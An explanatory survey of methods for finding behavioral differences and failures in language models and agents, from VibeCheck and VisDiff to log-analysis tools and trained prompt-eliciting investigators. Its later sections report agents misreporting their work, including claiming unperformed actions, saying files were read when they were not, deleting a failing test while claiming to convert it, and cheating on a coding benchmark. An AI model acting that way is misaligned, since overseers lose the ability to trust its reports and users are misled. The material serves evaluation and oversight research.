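If the judges give the same score to 70% of pairs, and would do so for 50% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1. VibeCheck's cut-off of 0.2 is lenient, because with chance agreement at 50%, the judges need to agree on only 60% of pairs.

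The other two measures apply to a whole list of traits. *Model-matching accuracy* is the share of new pairs for which the regression correctly identifies which model wrote which answer. *Preference-prediction accuracy* comes from a second regression, which uses the same scores to predict which answer the user preferred.

VibeCheck chooses its final ten traits by how well they identify the models and doesn't filter them by how well they predict preference. Dunlap and colleagues assume that the traits already matter to users because they instruct GPT-4o to find informative ones. The procedure therefore directly optimizes model-matching accuracy, and any success at predicting preferences is a by-product.

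### What human readers noticed

To test whether VibeCheck finds the same differences that people do, Dunlap and colleagues used a collection of questions that both people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had answered. Guo and colleagues, who built the collection in 2023, had recruited 200 annotators to read 100 to 200 comparisons of the human and GPT-3.5 answers and describe the differences. That work produced ten findings.

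Dunlap and colleagues judged that VibeCheck's ten traits matched eight of the human annotators' findings. Both lists describe ChatGPT's answers as longer, more formal, better organized and less emotional, and people's answers as more likely to cite sources. Some of the matches are loose. For example, they matched VibeCheck's observation that ChatGPT recommends professional help with the annotators' finding that its answers contain less bias and harmful information. Three of VibeCheck's traits match the same finding, that ChatGPT gives longer and more detailed answers, so the ten traits describe fewer than ten distinct differences.

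VibeCheck missed the findings that ChatGPT may fabricate facts and that it keeps strictly to the question, while people shift to other topics or respond to the question's implied meaning. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is the cause, since a model may be bad at noticing weaknesses it shares. Any model would struggle to spot fabrication with this method, because the procedure doesn't check facts and a false statement can be as fluent and confident as a true one. The second miss is less clear-cut, because VibeCheck's full list includes a similar trait that runs from focusing strictly on the topic to adding irrelevant context.

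### Why users liked Llama 3

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. Its 70-billion-parameter version soon ranked near GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The other two models did better on traditional benchmarks, so people wondered whether users liked something about Llama's style. Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on votes between Llama and either of the other models, using 839 pairs to find traits and another 839 to test them. Llama won half of these comparisons.

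Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier than its rivals' answers, with more formatting, more examples and less commentary on ethics. Arena users tended to prefer answers with humor, bold or italic type, and less commentary on ethics. These preferences could explain part of Llama's high ranking.

Llama also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the other models. Oddly, the judges agreed least about personal pronouns, with a kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.64 for bold and italics. A short program can count pronouns exactly, so it is a better choice than a judge model for traits like this.

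Dunlap and colleagues also tested whether searching for traits works better than using a ready-made list. To make the list, they had GPT-4o name ten common ways in which language models differ, such as formality, humor, conciseness and logical rigor, without showing it any answers. Dunlap's Berkeley dissertation, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), gives the results for this list next to VibeCheck's.

| Prompts (test pairs) | Traits | Model-matching accuracy | Preference-prediction accuracy | Average kappa |
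|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (839) | VibeCheck, one round | 68.7% | 60.0% | 0.42 |
| All (839) | VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.3% | 59.3% | 0.46 |
| All (839) | Ready-made | 72.1% | 61.1% | 0.51 |
| Science, math and coding (347) | VibeCheck, one round | 65.2% | 56.0% | 0.44 |
| Science, math and coding (347) | VibeCheck, three rounds | 68.7% | 57.3% | 0.45 |
| Science, math and coding (347) | Ready-made | 65.9% | 58.4% | 0.45 |
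| Writing and chat (277) | VibeCheck, one round | 74.1% | 60.6% | 0.51 |
| Writing and chat (277) | VibeCheck, three rounds | 77.2% | 62.0% | 0.49 |
| Writing and chat (277) | Ready-made | 75.0% | 59.5% | 0.52 |

After three rounds, VibeCheck told the models apart better than the ready-made list of traits did on all three sets of prompts, but it predicted preferences better only on writing and chat. In their abstract, Dunlap and colleagues report that VibeCheck predicts human preference with 61% accuracy, and in the introduction they write that it outperforms the ready-made list at this. In their table, however, the ready-made list scores 61.1% and VibeCheck scores 59.3%.

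The differences in preference prediction are small enough that they could be chance. VibeCheck did worse by about 15 pairs out of 839 on the full set and better by about 7 out of 277 on writing and chat. Its lead in model matching on the full set was about 69 pairs, which is much less likely to be chance. The extra rounds raised model matching on the full set by almost 12 points but left preference prediction about the same. This is expected, because the procedure looks for new traits in pairs where it confused the models, whether or not it had predicted the user's vote.

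A user who only wants to predict votes can therefore use the ready-made list instead of VibeCheck. VibeCheck's advantage is that it describes these particular models in more detail. A developer can see what to change from a specific trait like "Uses bold or italics to highlight key points", but not from a general one like "engagement".

### Summaries, math solutions and captions

Dunlap and colleagues then applied VibeCheck to three tasks without human votes, so GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers removed ties. For the first two tasks, they picked models that ranked close together on a public leaderboard but whose answers the judges did not choose equally often.

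| Task | Main differences | Model-matching accuracy | Preference-prediction accuracy | Preferred model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news: Cohere's Command X and TNLG v2 | Command X writes clear introductions and conclusions, includes specific examples and covers several viewpoints | 71.3% | 61.4% | Command X, 71.1% |
| Solving math problems: GPT-4o and Llama-405b | Llama-405b uses headings, a more conversational tone and overly detailed steps | 97.1% | 72.8% | GPT-4o, 76% |
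| Captioning photographs: GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4V tells a story and infers emotions, while Gemini describes the scene literally | 99.1% | 89.0% | GPT-4V, 80% |

In the math experiment, the researchers kept only problems that both models had solved, so wrong final answers can't explain the judges' preferences. The judges tended to favor solutions with a formal tone and frequent notation, and to disfavor those that over-explained.

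The accuracies for preference look less impressive next to the win rates. Always picking Command X's summary would have matched the judges' choice about 71% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the traits. Always picking GPT-4o's math solution would have been right about 76% of the time, compared with 72.8%. Since the math traits identified the models almost perfectly, the regression could have reached its score largely by learning that GPT-4o usually wins. For captions, the traits predicted preference better than always picking the model that usually wins. On Chatbot Arena, Llama won half the contests, so always picking one side would have been right 50% of the time, and the traits' 59.3% reflects some information about what users like.

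GPT-4o was one of the two judges that favored GPT-4o's math solutions, and Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that judge models tend to favor their own outputs. The caption comparison left out the photographs to save money, so a vivid caption that described the scene wrongly could have won.

### Prediction, repeat runs and cost

Even with human votes, a trait that predicts preference may not cause it. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of a model that writes more detailed answers. Users may prefer it because its answers are more accurate, in which case adding detail to another model's answers would not make users like them more.

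Traits that occur together raise the same problem. Llama's answers are funnier and more heavily formatted than its rivals'. If users cared only about formatting, humor could still predict their votes in an analysis that left formatting out. The regression can separate the two traits when both are on the list and sometimes occur apart, but it can't account for a trait that nobody proposed. A better test would be to rewrite the answers with and without the humor, keep everything else fixed, and collect new votes.

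Running VibeCheck again can also produce different traits, partly because GPT-4o reads only a small sample of pairs. A difference that appears in 5% of pairs has about a 36% chance of being absent from a random sample of 20. GPT-4o may also describe the same pairs differently in another run, and each later round depends on which pairs the earlier traits failed to explain. A trait found in several runs is more reliable than one found in a single run.

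Discovery takes little computation because it reads so few pairs, but validation takes much more. Testing ten traits on 839 pairs, with two judges and two orders, requires 33,560 judgments per round. Dunlap and colleagues chose inexpensive judges to limit the cost, and acknowledge that these judges are often wrong.

### Differences between sets of images

VibeCheck grew out of VisDiff, an image system that Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023). VisDiff compares two sets of images, which needn't come in pairs. One model captions 20 images from each set, GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences, and CLIP scores each proposal against every image. The researchers tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practicing yoga in the mountains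 versus people meditating there, its top description scored 61% and the best of its top five scored 80%, with half credit for partial matches.

VisDiff also compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It reported that version 2 produces more vibrant colors and more pictures with frames or borders, which was previously unknown. The researchers confirmed the color difference by measuring average saturation, which was 97.96 for version 2 and 93.49 for version 1 on prompts that VisDiff had not used to propose differences. Because VisDiff relies on CLIP, it would probably reject a correct proposal about a difference that CLIP's embeddings barely capture, such as which way a dog is facing.

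Two image generators may differ only on certain prompts, and an average over all prompts can hide this. Dunlap describes a later tool, CompCon, that searches for both the visual difference and the kind of prompt that produces it. CompCon drafts a description of those prompts, generates new prompts that fit it, and revises the description based on how many of them produce the difference. One finding was that the generator PixArt tends to draw wet streets when a prompt describes a desolate or unhappy city scene.

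### Later tools for comparing answers

Several newer tools address VibeCheck's cost and its small samples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces much of the reading with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs. The method runs all the answers through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of about 61,500 labeled features each answer activates. It then subtracts one model's feature frequencies from the other's to find the features that differ most, and a language model summarizes these as up to ten differences. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on models whose inner workings are secret.

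In one comparison, xAI's Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than other leading models and clarified ambiguities 20 points more often. For example, one riddle asked how many eggs had left a basket but mentioned only a carton. Grok-4 pointed out the mismatch and answered several possible versions of the question. Jiang and colleagues' method found larger differences on average than two methods modeled on VibeCheck and VisDiff, and those two cost two to eight times as much. Their method saves the most money when comparing many models, because the reader has to process each answer only once.

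In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model approach and tested it against a version of Jiang and colleagues' method, using 1,000 real user prompts to find differences and 500 others to check them. Unlike in the earlier comparison, the two methods performed about equally well on most measures, but they described what they found at different levels of abstraction. When a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language model reported tables that "present organized and structured information", whereas the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed the change, finding tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

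Kempf and colleagues also point out that a single score can hide two separate facts about a difference. They call the share of pairs in which it appears its *frequency*, and the share of those pairs in which it points to the right model its *accuracy*. Their criticism concerns Jiang and colleagues' measure, but it applies to VibeCheck's too, since

separability = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

In the friendliness example, the frequency is 0.8 and the accuracy is 6/8, or 0.75, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A trait that appears in 40% of pairs but always points to model A also gets 0.4.

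This matters most for rare, serious behaviors. Kempf and colleagues tested a small model whose training on risky financial advice had made it give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both methods found the harmful advice. The description of this behavior had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 test prompts. Its separability would be 0.034, so VibeCheck would have discarded it for falling below the cut-off of 0.05. That cut-off suits a search for a model's everyday style, but a team looking for dangerous behavior should set it lower or measure frequency and accuracy separately.

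Neither method succeeded with a second model, which researchers had trained to assume that its user was female. Both found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Comparing answers can reveal only differences that appear in them, and the assumption hardly ever showed in the answers to these prompts.

VibeCheck looks for differences across all prompts, while *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a search within one type of prompt at a time. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and states a difference, and a blinded test then checks on new data whether the statement distinguishes the two models. All answers to a given prompt are used either to find differences or to test them, so near-copies of the answers that suggested a difference can't help confirm it.

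StringSight, an open-source tool from Dunlap, combines several of these steps so that people can analyze their own data. A language model extracts behaviors from each answer, or from two answers side by side, and the tool groups similar behaviors and tests whether they are more common in one model. It can also correlate these behaviors with scores the user supplies.

Other tools measure style or look at much smaller units of text. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT uses more bold type and emojis than the version OpenAI offers to developers, so comparisons using the developer version may not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) describes the contexts in which one model generates particular words more easily than another. These can be as narrow as the "were" in "if you were", or an exclamation mark after an emotional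 statement.

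## Finding patterns in agents' logs and users' conversations

VibeCheck compares short answers to the same prompt, but the logs of AI agents can be enormous. An agent works through a task by running commands and using other tools, and its log, or transcript, records its messages, the tools it called and what they returned. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents doing AI research generated almost 13 million tokens.

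A pass or fail result doesn't show where in the log the agent went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a run can take hundreds of steps and fail because of one early decision. For example, an agent might misread the required file format at step 12, do the next 200 steps perfectly, and still fail. Often nobody has described the mistake in advance, so there is no rubric to apply.

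Language models can struggle to locate the decisive step in a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested them on failed runs by teams of agents. Models that read the whole log at once named the responsible agent 51% to 55% of the time, depending on the setting, but the right step only 4% to 14% of the time. When they read the log one step at a time, they found the right step 7% to 26% of the time, but named the right agent only 26% to 35% of the time. The paper suggests that a model needs the full log to judge which agent was responsible, but has trouble retrieving a detail from so much text. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) still warns that model judges can be unreliable over long runs. Training a specialized model is an alternative, but it usually requires people to mark the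 decisive step in many failed runs, which is expensive, and the right answer is often ambiguous.

It helps to compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task, as Transluce did with its tool Docent.

### How Docent divides the work

A Docent user asks a question in ordinary language, and a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code turns it into what Transluce calls an analysis plan. Query steps use a database language to select and group runs. Reading steps give each selected run to a language model, which returns a summary or a score and cites the passages it relied on. The user can inspect the plan before any reading starts.

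Transluce demonstrated this on SWE-rebench, which tests whether agents can solve recent programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A query step selected 200 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, and in a reading step GPT-5.5 rated each run from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating. The team found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

Deciding in advance which runs the model will read is a useful precaution, because agents that review material on their own often skip some of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, and in two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened. Docent's citations let the user check a claim against the log, but they don't reveal relevant passages that the model read and failed to mention.

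Users still make many choices in an analysis like this, including how to word the prompt and which behaviors to ask about. Pilditch and colleagues warn that these choices make results hard to reproduce. Their tool, Transect, stores the task description and list of behaviors in a reusable file, and places the model's labels on a timeline next to the recorded events. In the 13-million-token evaluation, it showed that agents mostly did operational work and wrote up papers, and made little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses.

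### Why GPT-5.1 Codex scored below GPT-5 Codex

Terminal-Bench tests how well agents carry out complex tasks at a computer's command line. On its public leaderboard, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, while its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, scored 43.4%. Both used the same scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. Transluce reran the benchmark to study the logs, and the newer model scored 11.4 points lower than its predecessor.

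Claude Code wrote a script that paired each failed run with the other model's successful run on the same task, which gave more than 100 pairs. A judge model then wrote a short paragraph on the cause of each failure. Because both runs in a pair attempted the same task, differences in task difficulty can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded. But the script used the same successful run for every failure on a task, so an unusual success could have affected several comparisons.

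Across tasks, GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file while writing to it. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long processes, such as training a model or installing large software packages.

Timeout counts supported this pattern. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. Terminal-Bench's system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, does not mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher than GPT-5 Codex.

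The logs suggest that the newer model scored lower on command-line work because it chose slower methods under a time limit that nobody had told it about. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that the model had become worse at this work. The gap is partly due to the test, and it might shrink or reverse if the prompt stated the limit or the limit were longer.

The 7-point reversal is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because dropping the tasks with timeouts can favor the model that times out more. Suppose two models each solve half of 100 tasks, independently of each other. When stuck, the newer model keeps trying until time runs out, while the older one submits a wrong answer early. The only tasks without a timeout are then the 50 that the newer model solved. It scores 100% on them and the older model scores about 50%, although the two are equally good. The benchmark also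 has only 89 tasks, so a 7-point lead on some of them amounts to six tasks at most. The evidence supports roughly what Transluce claims, that timeouts are the probable cause of the regression. Running both models again with more time would be a better test.

It is also debatable whether a timeout should count as a failure of the model. The benchmark's makers think it should. When a company changed the time limits for its agent, Terminal-Bench (2025) replaced the agent's score with a footnote until the company resubmitted, explaining that the change altered the tasks and made the score impossible to compare with others. On that view, 36.9% correctly measures how often GPT-5.1 Codex finishes the work within the limits, but it is a poor measure of how often the model could do the work without them.

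The test setup had other problems. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released a new version that fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, and thanked Transluce's Docent team, among others, for feedback. Eight tasks had given agents too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Nine relied on outside software or data that had changed since the benchmark's release. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, including one that specified a database query in one dialect but was tested for another. After the fixes, the accuracy of Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%.

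### When agents claim work they didn't do

Comparing an agent's claims about its actions with the log of a single run can reveal some failures. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, published by Transluce in April 2025, examined over 1,000 conversations with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found cases where it claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would miss these false claims whenever the answer was right. The study couldn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them, because the model had not been released.

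In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for the same kind of dishonesty in ordinary use, across about 8,600 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's staff. Zhang began with an existing account of agents that create a false impression of success, then read individual sessions and picked two behaviors to measure. The first, *overselling*, is presenting work as more complete or better checked than it is. The second, *monitor evasion*, is weakening the review of that work without permission. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work.

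To count such cases, Zhang gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable an informal description of each behavior and some annotated transcripts. Claude Fable drafted a rubric, which people then corrected. A judge model used the rubric to decide whether a session contained the behavior, whether that decision was close, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as code going into live use without review.

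| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

For overselling, that is about 86 sessions in SWE-chat and about four at Transluce. The rubrics were the same, so the difference must come from who was using the agents, for what, and with which models. Neither figure is a general rate for coding agents. Zhang also warns against using the data to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. The team took particular care to avoid false alarms among the severe cases, so the judge may have missed some real severe cases.

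The rates are much higher when the task invites the behavior. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the agent left files unopened in two-thirds of runs. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user about the unopened files, and it often claimed to have read everything. Roughly half of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. The researchers had planted defects in the material, and agents that overclaimed missed them almost twice as often as agents that opened every file.

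### Using users' reactions as a signal

A chatbot's conversations seldom include a record of actions to check its claims against, and a company with millions of conversations needs a way to choose which to examine closely. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used users' reactions to choose. Judge models searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. They then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and supported each diagnosis with quotations. Models then grouped the diagnoses by theme.

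Some users had complained outright. One asked for a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should remove a few cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user reported that all the data was gone. A judge reading only the code would have struggled to see the mistake. Another user waited hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it. Each offer was harmless on its own, but the repetition annoyed the user.

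Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful guide to which conversations to check first, but most violations may still occur in the others. Sheahan gives the ratio without the underlying rates. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and violations were twice as common in those as in the rest, that 10% would contain only about 18% of all violations. Conversations with worsening mood would contain half of all violations only if they made up a third of all conversations.

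To check the method, OpenAI compared the judges' findings on three of its models with what was already known about them. GPT-5's problems concerned tone more often than GPT-4o's did. Its tone was less colloquial, which matches complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. GPT-5 also made fewer untrue statements and dealt better with situations covered by OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. All these differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

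The match with public feedback and release notes is good evidence that the judges detect real differences, at least those large enough for users to notice. It is less clear how much of each difference is due to the model. VibeCheck gives two models the same prompts, but these conversations came from each model's users, who may bring different problems to different models.

OpenAI also tested the judges on conversations that human experts had labeled. More capable judges were better both at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at rating their severity from 0 to 7, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of the older o1. The test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, which makes a judge's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. For example, if a judge catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, 94% of its alarms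 would be correct when half the conversations contain a problem, but only 14% would be correct when 1% do.

The larger weakness is that the search misses failures when the user seems content. Sheahan describes a user who had ChatGPT polish a message asking someone for a gift card, in a way that resembled a romance scam. The judges noticed the conversation only because the user's pleas for money read like distress, and Sheahan calls this a "fortunate catch". They would have missed a calmer scammer. They would also miss a user who believes a false answer, enjoys being flattered, or loses data to a bad macro and never returns to the conversation. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users seemed not to notice, but only when something else in the conversation made the user's mood appear to worsen. OpenAI could estimate how much the search misses by reading a random sample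 of the conversations in which the user's mood didn't appear to worsen.

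## Training a model to elicit a named behavior

OpenAI's search could only find things ChatGPT had already done. A developer may want to know whether any input brings out a particular behavior, even if no log contains an example. Li and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, train an investigator model to search for such inputs. It writes a single prompt meant to elicit either an exact string or a response that meets a rubric.

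### The objective

When the behavior is writing an exact string y, the best prompt is the x that maximizes p_m(y | x), the probability that the target model m writes y after x. Finding it is hard because there are so many candidates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

Earlier methods often ran a new search for every string. Li and colleagues instead train one investigator model, p_θ(x | y), which reads a desired response y and writes a prompt x. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and producing a prompt for a new string then takes little more than generating a few lines of text. Statisticians call this amortization. It works because the same skill applies to many behaviors. For example, an investigator that has learned to lead into a passage about teaching can also lead into one about red pandas. A user who cares about only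 one behavior can't spread the training over many, so a direct search may take less computation.

Training tries to maximize

L = R + β₁H(p_θ) − β₂H(p_θ, p_m)

The reward R is the average of log p_m(y | x) over the wanted strings y and the investigator's prompts x, so it rises as the target m becomes more likely to write those strings.

H(p_θ) is the investigator's entropy, the average of −log p_θ(x | y). It is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts for the same string. Without this term, the investigator could use "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" or an equivalent prompt every time, which works but reveals only one fact about the target.

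H(p_θ, p_m) is the average of −log p_m(x), which is high when the prompts are improbable as text, so subtracting it favors fluent prompts. Methods that optimize a prompt token by token often produce gibberish, which people can't interpret and developers can easily detect. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency count relative to success.

### The link to Bayesian inference

When both weights are 1, the objective has a familiar meaning. Bayes' rule gives

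p_m(x | y) = p_m(y | x) × p_m(x) / p_m(y)

The left side is the posterior, the probability that the prompt was x given that the response was y. The prior, p_m(x), is the probability that the target would write the prompt itself. Taking logarithms and substituting into L gives

L = average of [log p_m(y) − KL(p_θ(x | y) ‖ p_m(x | y))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The investigator can't change log p_m(y), so it can raise L only by moving closer to the posterior. Given a response, a perfect investigator would write each prompt as often as that prompt precedes the response in text generated by the target.

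Suppose that only two prompts can produce "over the lazy dog". A request to repeat the phrase has a prior of 0.001 and succeeds 90% of the time, while "The quick brown fox jumps" has a prior of 0.01 and succeeds 60% of the time. Multiplying each prior by its success rate gives 0.0009 and 0.006, so the posterior is 13% for the repetition request and 87% for the continuation prompt. The repetition request produces the phrase more reliably, but the continuation prompt is more likely to have produced it because its prior is ten times higher.

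In their experiment on web text, Li and colleagues used weights of 0.6 for diversity and 0.1 for fluency. The best possible investigator then writes x with a probability proportional to

p_m(y | x)^(1/β₁) × p_m(x)^(β₂/β₁)

The exponent on the prior is now only 1/6, so how natural a prompt is matters much less. In the example, repetition rises from 13% to 57%. An investigator trained with these weights finds prompts that work and are reasonably fluent, but the mix of prompts it writes can't be used to tell which ones usually lead to the response.

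### Learning from reversed pairs

Running a language model from prompt to response is easy, so Li and colleagues record the target's responses to existing prompts, then train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. For the experiment on web text, they made a million pairs with Llama-3.1 8B as the target and trained the investigator starting from another copy of the same model.

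Nobody has to label these pairs, and none can be wrong, because the target did give that response to that prompt. Steinhardt proposes extending the idea from prompts to whole experiments by training an oversight model to predict any fact recorded in an experiment from the other facts. A reversed pair is the simplest case, where the two facts are the prompt and the response. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that every well-defined question about a model's behavior can be put in this form. So far this is a research plan with worked examples, and Li and colleagues' investigators are an early, narrow instance of the approach.

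After supervised training on reversed pairs, the investigator writes prompts on the right topic. Given a response about teaching strategies, for example, it writes prompts about education. But it learns by imitating prompts, and this stage doesn't reward it for making the target write that exact response.

### Rewarding prompts that work

In the next stage, the investigator writes several prompts for the same string, and the training program calculates how probable each one makes that string. It then forms pairs, each with a better prompt x_w and a worse prompt x_l, and trains the investigator with direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method maximizes the average over pairs of

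log σ(β × [log(p_θ(x_w | y) / p_ref(x_w | y)) − log(p_θ(x_l | y) / p_ref(x_l | y))])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and p_ref is a copy of the investigator from before the update. The expression grows when the better prompt gains probability relative to that copy and the worse one loses it. Li and colleagues can repeat the process, each time collecting new prompts from the improved investigator.

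Training the investigator requires only the strings the target should produce and access to the target's token probabilities, not prompts known to elicit those strings. The training data can therefore include strings for which nobody has found a prompt.

Too much of this training makes the investigator worse. In one test, its prompts succeeded more often over the first rounds of DPO, but their success rate later fell sharply as the investigator began to write gibberish. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because the training pairs had become nearly alike.

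Even before that point, DPO tends to settle on a single strategy. It approximately optimizes L, but uses one weight, β, for both diversity and fluency, so a researcher can't adjust diversity separately. In some runs the investigator learned mainly to put the desired string in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it.

### Penalizing strategies already found

Li and colleagues therefore run DPO several times and change the reward between rounds. In round i, a prompt earns

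log p_m(y | x) − λ log p_θ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾(x | y)

where p_θ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ is the average of the investigators from all earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. Because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, subtracting it gives a bonus to prompts that the earlier investigators rarely wrote. With the weights used for web text, λ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

The two prompts for "over the lazy dog" show the effect. We ignore fluency here and assume that after the first round the investigator uses repetition 95% of the time and continuation the other 5%.

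| | Repetition | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the target writes the string | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reward in round 1 (natural logarithm of the row above) | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| Share of prompts after round 1 | 95% | 5% |
| Bonus in round 2 (−0.5 × logarithm of the share) | 0.03 | 1.50 |
| Reward in round 2 | −0.08 | 0.99 |

Repetition has the higher reward in the first round because it works more often. In the second round, continuation gets a much larger bonus for being rare, which gives it the higher reward. The training pairs will then favor continuation, so the new investigator will switch to it.

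Whether the investigator switches from repetition to continuation depends on the weight λ. At λ = 0.5, continuation earns a higher reward than repetition once the first investigator uses repetition more than about 69% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the rewards in the second round would be −0.10 for repetition and −0.21 for continuation, so the investigator would not switch.

If the second investigator used continuation 95% of the time, the average of the two investigators would be split evenly between repetition and continuation. Both strategies would get the same bonus in the third round, and the third investigator would return to repetition. A real target responds to many strategies, so there is usually a third one to find. Li and colleagues saw this with a passage about the red panda. The first-round DPO investigator mostly repeated the passage. The second-round investigator began with a list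 of facts, such as the animal's common names, size and weight. The third-round investigator wrote the opening of an article that the passage could plausibly continue.

The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for optimizing a function in steps. Each step replaces the difficult part of the function with a straight-line approximation at the current point, solves the easier problem that results, and averages the solution into the current one. Here the difficult part is R + (β₁ − β₂)H(p_θ). Its derivative with respect to the probability of a prompt is

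log p_m(y | x) − (β₁ − β₂)(log p_θ(x | y) + 1)

This is the reward above, apart from a constant that is the same for every prompt. The penalty on old strategies therefore follows from the diversity term in L, and Li and colleagues didn't have to add it by hand. DPO handles the remaining penalty, which is for straying from fluent text.

Over nine rounds, results improved little after about the fourth. Success and fluency fell in the second round, when the penalty stopped the model from using its favorite strategy, and then recovered. When Li and colleagues gave later rounds more weight in the average, the prompts became slightly more successful and fluent but less varied, and the overall objective was worse than with a simple average.

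The penalty can also become too narrow. If an investigator has collapsed to nearly one wording, a penalty based on it discourages only that wording and has little effect on close variants. In some experiments, Li and colleagues therefore calculated the penalty from an early version of the first investigator, which already used the same general strategy but worded it in more ways.

### Strings with a known prompt

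To test the whole procedure, Li and colleagues built a set of 4,096 target strings, each known to have at least one good prompt. They took 64-token openings from web pages, continued each one with a version of Llama-3.1 8B that had not been trained as a chatbot, and used the continuations as the targets. The investigator was not given the openings and could succeed with a different prompt.

| Investigator | Average score | Average of the best score per string | Entropy |
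|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The scores are log-probabilities of the wanted string, so values closer to zero are better. For the third column, the investigator wrote several prompts per string, usually 25, and only the best one counted.

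DPO raised the average score but cut entropy by more than half. The combined investigator has a worse average than DPO alone, because its average is the mean of the four rounds, two of which did worse than supervised training. It does better only when it gets several tries. A list of facts may elicit a string that repetition doesn't, so the best prompt from a varied set beats the best from a uniform one. The DPO investigator is the better choice when only one prompt can be tried per behavior.

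The table ranks the investigators against one another but leaves out the scores of the original openings, so it doesn't show whether any investigator reached the stated goal of matching a prompt known to work.

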